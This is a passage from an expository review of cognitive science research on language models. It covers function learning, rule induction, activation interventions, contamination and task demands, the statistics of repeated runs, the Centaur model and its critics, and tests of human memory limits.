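Numbers in a prompt can reveal a learner's prior more directly than coins do. For example, a learner might be told that an input of 10 gives an output of 5, then asked what an input of 12 gives. A learner that expects smooth functions will say something close to 5, while one that expects jagged functions will rely less on the example.

A Gaussian process expresses such expectations precisely. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel is a formula that gives the correlation between the outputs at two inputs from the distance between those inputs. The kernel's length scale controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With a length scale of 8, the correlation for inputs 2 apart is 0.97 under a common smooth kernel and 0.78 under a common rough one. If the average output is zero and there is no noise, the predictions at 12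 are 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 and 0.78 × 5 = 3.9.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew functions from four such processes and gave Qwen3 models up to 49 input-output pairs. They told the model in the prompt that it was a number predictor and should give only the next output. They compared its errors with those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, which predicts about as well as any method can, and those of a program that copied the output of the nearest input.

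The Qwen3 models' errors fell well below those of the copying program and generally approached those of the Gaussian process as examples accumulated. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the 32-billion-parameter model was not clearly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Other families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the largest ever beat the copying program, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

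However, the copying program is easy to beat. In the published settings, the random noise is as large as the variation in the functions, and a copied output includes its own noise. A program that always answered zero, the long-run average, would do at least as well. Measuring how close a model comes to the Gaussian process is more informative.

Even a perfect match between a language model's predictions and those of a Gaussian process would not rule out the example-based account. A Gaussian process predicts a weighted sum of the outputs it has seen, and the kernel determines the weights, so it is both a Bayesian learner and an example-based one. The results can therefore exclude only crude kinds of comparison, such as copying the output of the nearest example.

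To find out which functions the models were biased towards, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable the models' answers were under different kernels. For functions with one input, the rough kernel scored best, which is surprising because people expect smooth functions. But rough kernels have an advantage under this method, because their predictions are vaguer and wrong answers lower their scores less. The rough kernel even scored best on answers from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. After a correction, smoother kernels fitted the models' answers better in some cases, although short length scales still fitted better than long ones. There is therefore some evidence that the models are biased towards functions whose outputs become unrelated over short distances, but little evidence that they are biased towards jagged functions.

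The researchers also trained the models further on smooth functions. They used supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce the correct outputs, and reinforcement learning, where it gets a higher reward for a smaller error. Both methods brought the models' errors closer to those of the Gaussian process and made their answers about smooth functions more probable under the smooth kernel. On rough functions, fine-tuning often made the answers fit worse, while reinforcement learning improved them.

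In-weights learning can therefore change what a model infers from its prompt, as the Bayesian account predicts. But part of the change may just be greater accuracy, because a model that makes fewer random errors will fit every kernel better. Training seems to have reduced such errors in Llama 3.1 8B, since its answers became more probable under all the kernels.

### Learning logical rules

The blue circle is the simplest case of a task that psychologists have used since the 1950s. In a version by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, people saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape. They said which objects in each set were "wudsy", then saw the right answers. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) put this task into words for language models in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted the paper for its February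 2026 issue, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

In 34 of the 112 rules, the answer depended only on the object's own features, combined with "and", "or" and "not". In the other 78, it could depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The table gives accuracy over the last quarter of about 75 objects. The Bayesian program searches for rules built from ready-made logical operators.

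| Learner | Rules about the object itself | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Bayesian program | 99.4% | 88.1% |

These scores don't show that the models formed rules, so Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule before labelling each set. For the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but the last rule it stated was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian program. Stating a rule also lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 93.4% on the simpler rules and 68.7% on the others.

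The line between rule-based and example-based learning is less clear in GPT-4's wrong rules than with the blue circle. When the true rule was "circle or blue, but not both", GPT-4's final rule was large green circles or medium yellow circles. When the true rule was "the same colour as another object", its final rule was large circles, medium triangles, or small circles that were not green, which fitted only 39% of the labels it had seen. None of its final rules referred to the other objects in the set. A long list joined by "or" has the form of a rule, but it is close to a memory of the wudsy objects.

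Loo and colleagues then compared the course of learning, object by object. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, changing about 2% of its parameters, and tested it on new lists of objects. It explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian program did. When fine-tuned on the correct answers instead, Gemma was more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules does not fully account for its match to people.

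The match held when Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning, which makes rule-specific tricks an unlikely explanation. It did not extend to rules about which colour was in the majority or minority in a set, where the fine-tuned model did no better than the original. They think fine-tuning made the model give familiar concepts more human-like weights and did not teach it new concepts.

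They also infer that the model probably goes through similar hypotheses to people. That is possible, but Gemma had over a hundred million adjustable parameters for imitating human answers, far more than the Bayesian program, which earlier researchers had also fitted to people's answers. They also accept that they can't determine from the results whether the model's advantage comes from its logical concepts or from how it revises its hypotheses.

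### Changing the activations

Different learning procedures can give the same answers, as with Gaussian processes, so behaviour alone may never be enough to determine which one a model uses. Editing a model's activations while it runs can provide a different kind of evidence.

Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards in its prompt. They analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features. Some features closely tracked the prediction error, and editing them changed the model's behaviour.

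The equations fitted to Claude's choices in the casinos showed only that Claude chose as if prediction errors were driving it, and a habit of repeating choices might have produced the same pattern. Finding a prediction error in the activations would not prove that it affects choices either, since it could be a by-product that nothing else in the network uses. The edits show that Llama does use its prediction error, but they don't show what Claude was doing or rule out other ways of arriving at the same choice.

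*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a structure a model builds from its prompt causes its answers. The prompt pairs descriptions with words and ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". Llama 3.1 70B got 74.6% right after one example and 88.0% after 24.

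From about the middle of the network onwards, the activations for different concepts kept nearly the same arrangement from layer to layer. With more examples, the arrangement also became more alike from one set of examples to another. It occupied a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions among the thousands available. The researchers then intervened on this subspace, using random subspaces of the same size as a control:

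| Intervention | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the example descriptions, then restore only the subspace from an intact run | Recovers up to 91% of the loss | Information from the examples passes through the subspace |
| Delete the subspace | The right word becomes much less probable, but performance doesn't collapse | The model uses the subspace but has other routes |
| Delete everything else | Little loss until the last layers | The subspace holds nearly all the information needed |
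| Add the difference between two concepts, measured with other examples | Shifts the answer from one concept towards the other | The arrangement does the same job in different prompts |

The recovery figure is for the best layer, around layer 40 of 80. At the worst layers, deleting the subspace cut the probability of the right word to less than 40% of its original value. Deletion did less damage when the prompt contained more examples. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on the subspace more robustly, but it could also mean that extra examples strengthen the other routes. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

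The last intervention adds the most to what behaviour can show. A difference taken from a prompt with one set of examples worked almost as well in a prompt with a different set as a difference taken from that second prompt itself. If the model used unrelated procedures for the two sets, the transferred difference should have had no systematic effect. Correct answers alone could not rule this out, because unrelated procedures can both produce them.

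None of this shows whether the model uses rules or compares examples, because the task depends mostly on what the model already knows about moons and other things. Researchers could apply the same method to the blue circle. Changing what the model's activations record about the red circle's shape should change its answer if it compares examples, but not if it uses a colour rule.

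## When a human-like answer does not show a human-like process

Most researchers can't edit the activations of leading commercial models, so they have to infer how the models work from their answers. But a model can match people's answers for reasons that have little to do with how people think.

### Puzzles the model has already read

Training text contains many of psychology's classic puzzles, often alongside the right answer and the usual mistake. Researchers call it contamination when test items appear in a model's training text. A model trained on descriptions of a puzzle can produce the right answer, or even the typical human error, without working through it.

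The simplest way to check whether a model is recalling a known answer is to change the numbers. In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) used variations on this puzzle. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50 and the tempting answer is $3, so recalling the price of the ball doesn't help. The larger models still strongly favored the tempting answers.

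A memorised number can't explain that error, but a memorised habit of subtracting one price from the other could, and a model might pick up that habit from the many versions of this puzzle in print. New items also can no longer be assumed to be new to a model once they are published, and these items were public before the release of Gemma, one of the model families that Hu and Frank tested.

Each way of altering an item removes one kind of recall and leaves another:

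| Change | What a model can no longer recall | What it may still recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words, such as "property P" | Facts about the property | Facts about the categories, and published findings on such tasks |
| New numbers | The answer | A method, or a common mistake |
| New cover story | The wording | How people behave in a task with this structure |

GPT-3 solved the four-card puzzle with the cards in one order but failed when they were rearranged. This suggests recall, but a general sensitivity to order could also be responsible, since the order of two arguments affected GPT-3.5's choices in property induction. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by trying all 24 orders of the cards. A model that recalls the answer should succeed mainly in the published order, while a model that favors certain positions should keep choosing them whatever cards are there.

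In another case, the alteration made little difference. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data included the two-step task with spaceships and planets, but not a version with magic carpets. The researchers scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, the average surprisal of people's actual choices in natural logarithms. Lower is better. For people who had played the carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 60%. A cognitive model designed for the task scored 0.61, equivalent to 54%.

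So Centaur's success didn't depend on sentences about spaceships. But the two stories have the same structure, and Centaur had already learned how people behave in tasks with that structure. The test was fair in that the human data also came from the new version. Researchers often overlook this, but it matters because an altered puzzle may be harder for people as well as models.

### When the format hides an ability

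Infants of six to nine months can't talk yet, but they look at an object when someone names it. A psychologist who only recorded speech would conclude that the infants don't know the word. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties that come from the test itself, such as having to speak or remember several things at once.

Hu and Frank asked whether task demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and puzzles like the chair and the coat, the model had to either write the answer or just give it a higher probability than the listed alternatives. For word prediction and grammar, they either asked the model a question or read its probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy had done.

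The harder format (writing, or answering a question) generally lowered scores, and the gap between formats tended to be wider in smaller models, a trend that was statistically significant for everything except the puzzles. For most of the tasks, the gap was measured in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gets 80% of items right by choosing and 30% by writing, while a large one gets 95% and 85%. The gap is 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for the large one. A researcher who looked only at written answers would find the large model 55 points better, but the difference is 15 points in the easier format.

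Ten snapshots of one model, OLMo 7B, from different stages of its training showed a similar pattern. On both tasks tested, the easier format revealed the ability earlier in training.

Guessing may explain part of the result. A model that knows nothing will be right about half the time when it chooses between two answers, and almost never when it has to write one. The weakest model would have the widest gap even if it had no hidden ability. This explanation doesn't apply to grammar, where both formats had two options, or to word prediction, where there were no options to guess from. In both, the gap still shrank as models got larger, although the evidence for grammar was weak (p = 0.046).

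Task demands can make a model look worse than a child. A child can watch a blicket machine light up, while GPT-3 had to read a list of events and write out all the blickets. If the child succeeds and GPT-3 fails, GPT-3 may be worse at causal reasoning, or its version of the task may have been harder.

A matched comparison gives people and models the same instructions and practice. The instructions in Han's property induction study differed, since only GPT-4 was told to reason before choosing. If people play three practice rounds with feedback, the prompt should contain three such rounds, although PaLM's blicket answers suggest that a model may copy the form of a badly written example.

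Attention checks are harder to match between people and models. Han's group excluded the people who failed them, which probably raised the human scores. A model can't get bored, but it can misread the rules, so researchers can ask it to restate them. They can also decide in advance which replies to discard, and report the results with and without them.

A person and a model may be doing different tasks even when the wording is the same. In a digit-span test, people see the digits one at a time and have to hold them in memory, whereas a model can access the whole list in its prompt as it answers.

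Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two mistakes that researchers make when they take people as the standard. The first is overlooking task demands that hide a model's competence, and the second is dismissing a model's strategy because it differs from the human one. A model that solves a puzzle in an unfamiliar way has still solved it, even if we can't learn anything about people from its success.

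### Fifty runs of one model

Researchers sometimes run a model 50 times on the same prompt and compare the results with those of 50 people. The runs differ only in which tokens were sampled, while the people differ in age, memory, mood and how they understood the question. The runs show quite precisely how one model responds to one prompt, but very little about other models or even other wordings of the prompt.

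Because the runs vary so little, tiny differences can look important. Suppose people average 60 points on a task with a standard deviation of 15, while a model's runs have a standard deviation of only 1. Changing one word in the prompt raises the model's average from 63 to 64. With 50 runs for each prompt, a t-test divides this one-point difference by its standard error:

standard error = √(1²/50 + 1²/50) = 0.2

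The result is 5, which chance alone would produce less than once in 100,000 experiments. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 1, which psychologists usually call a large effect. Relative to the variation among people, the same difference is only 0.07.

Repeated runs can also inflate the sample size. In Samiei's study, each model played 24 blicket games, made up of six arrangements repeated four times. If the repeats always came out the same, the 24 games provide only as much evidence as six, and the standard error of a 90% success rate would be about 12 percentage points instead of 6. More runs won't help with either problem. The researcher has to vary the items, the wording and the models, and include each of these in the analysis.

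Some researchers give each run of a model a different persona to try to simulate a varied group of participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested personas on Psych-201, a collection of experiment transcripts from 208,021 people. They put facts about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, before the transcript. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses, with effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02. Personas might still make the overall spread of answers look more human.

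The same study found that instruction tuning, reasoning training and training on images all made models worse at predicting people. The average effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The training must have changed which answers the models favour, because their favourite answers matched people's responses less often than before. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, since it worsens a model's negative log-likelihood without changing its favourite answer. For example, if 70% of people choose A, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has a negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has 1.39.

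Two groups can also have the same average but very different distributions of scores. Suppose half of the people in a group can remember five digits and the other half nine, while a model remembers seven on every run. Both average seven, but no person scores seven. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, therefore compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is two digits. To measure human-likeness, they divide the distance by the range of possible scores and subtract the result from 1. If the range is 20 digits, this model scores 0.9, so the distributions can differ substantially even when the human-likeness score is high.

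### Centaur's accuracy

Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B. They kept its weights fixed and added small trainable components, equal to 0.15% of its parameters. The training data, Psych-101, contains transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Training scored Centaur only on its predictions of these choices, so it did not train the model to write instructions or feedback.

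They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Equivalent probability of each actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Llama before this training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Cognitive models designed for each task | 0.56 | 57% |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. On a game with three slot machines, it scored 0.42 against 0.98 for a cognitive model (lower is better), although its training data had no three-machine games. On logic problems, which were also absent from its training experiments, it scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92.

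The cognitive models were at a disadvantage because they had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and then use it to predict that person's other choices. Centaur could adapt to each new person using that person's earlier choices, which were in the prompt. This ability is useful for prediction, but the critics doubt that it has much to do with the tasks.

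### What the critics changed

People often repeat their last choice, so a program can predict some of their choices without knowing what the task is. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns like this. In their tests, Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

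In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted, and on all four when they were replaced with an order to answer J every time. When everything except the choices was deleted, it beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

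The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt still showed the participant's earlier choices, which were not all J. A good predictor should ignore the instruction, since the participant evidently isn't following it. Centaur's predictions also got significantly worse under every change, so it had been using some of the missing text.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test, with 27 experiments and eight smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change:

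retention = (chance score − score after the change) ÷ (chance score − original score)

The scores are negative log-likelihoods. With two options, chance is 0.693, so a model whose score worsens from 0.45 to 0.49 retains 0.203 ÷ 0.243, or about 0.84. These are the averages they found:

| What the prompt contained | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
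| Minimal instructions, with details replaced by phrases like "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and the earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Deleting the instructions caused only a small loss, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But earlier choices alone were not enough on average, although they were enough on the two tasks that Oh and Gobet shared with Xie and Zhu. The models relied mainly on what participants saw and what they won.

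Random guessing would give a retention of 0. These models had negative retention, probably because the masked prompts were unlike anything in their training and produced confident mistakes. Some of the drop may therefore come from the strange text, and the models could rely less on the missing details than the full drop would imply.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters performed as well as their reproduction of Centaur, at least for new participants in familiar experiments. They recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see how much a theory still has to explain, but they don't regard the models themselves as theories.

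### Predicting a player and playing alone

Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another for 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulation that uses this rule to make its own choices will never change machines.

Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a game with two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, with the rates swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than an ordinary Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, with its own choices added to the prompt, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama switched machines more as the simulated learner did.

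The learner in that comparison was a set of equations, but for the horizon task Namazova's group had human data. Centaur, playing alone, did not show the effect that having more choices left has on people. This seems to conflict with the earlier report by Binz and colleagues that, in their own simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people in this task and explored uncertain machines to a similar degree. Namazova's group measured how often Centaur chose the better machine as each game went on, while Binz's group measured total reward and a fitted bonus for uncertainty. Nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same simulations.

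Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that a model can predict behavior without explaining it, and that it's unclear what psychologists would learn even from one that behaved just like a person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of the two-step task, where Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning and repeating rewarded choices but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

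*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could probably fit any data with regularities, human or not. Binz's group had found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. This difference doesn't rule out the objection, because Centaur had learned from human choices, and a model trained on the artificial agent's choices might predict that agent just as well.

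### What Centaur's authors did next

Binz's group doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the critics, but two of its later papers are relevant. One of them, the 2026 study of Psych-201, found that Centaur's training improved predictions on tasks it hadn't trained on, with an average effect size of 0.28. This is evidence against the idea that Centaur learned only the quirks of its training experiments.

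*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) addresses the missing mechanism with CORE, a model built from familiar psychological ideas. CORE reads a transcript and keeps a memory that fades. For each event, it stores only the difference between the event and what its memory predicted, much as the learning rule for slot machines does. It stacks several such memories in layers, and the later ones tend to change more slowly.

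CORE predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. The researchers also ran CORE through the experiments by itself, the kind of test Namazova's group had asked for, and it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It reproduced 42 when its forgetting mechanism was removed, and only 22 when it had a single layer. It did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it has no information about the world outside the experiments.

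The comparison with Centaur isn't entirely fair, because CORE had trained on other people's sessions from the same experiments, while Centaur had not trained on all of them. An ordinary transformer that Binz and Schulz fitted for comparison also beat Centaur overall, by nearly half of CORE's margin. But CORE beat that transformer in all 62 studies, so its design seems to help. Removing forgetting shows that CORE needs it to match people. This doesn't show whether people forget in the same way, but CORE's account of forgetting is definite enough to test in an experiment.

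### Human limits

Bowers and colleagues also objected that Centaur lacks basic limits of the human mind. In their tests it could recall up to 256 digits, while people can recall about seven, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025).

Wang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for human memory limits. They gave the models and 50 people ten memory tasks, such as repeating digits, retelling a story and finding routes on a memorised map. With ordinary instructions, every model was close to perfect on every task. All of them recalled lists of 20 digits, the longest in the test, while people averaged 6.88 digits.

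Telling the models to imitate a person did not change their digit scores. Reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few. GPT-5.4 came closer to the human scores when its prompt included the results of five real participants on the same task. Including results from a different memory task made little difference. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have copied the pattern of scores in its prompt without inferring a general limit on memory.

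To mimic human working memory, the researchers then had the model summarise the material in at most four labelled notes and answer from the notes alone. On digit span, this raised the human-likeness of Qwen3-8B by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit was less consistent for longer texts, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no benefit on questions about a factual passage.

The models that matched people's scores did not forget as people do. When models with the memory reminder got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. These models typically changed one or two digits in the middle of an otherwise correct list, while models that used notes tended to lose the end of the list. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with notes.
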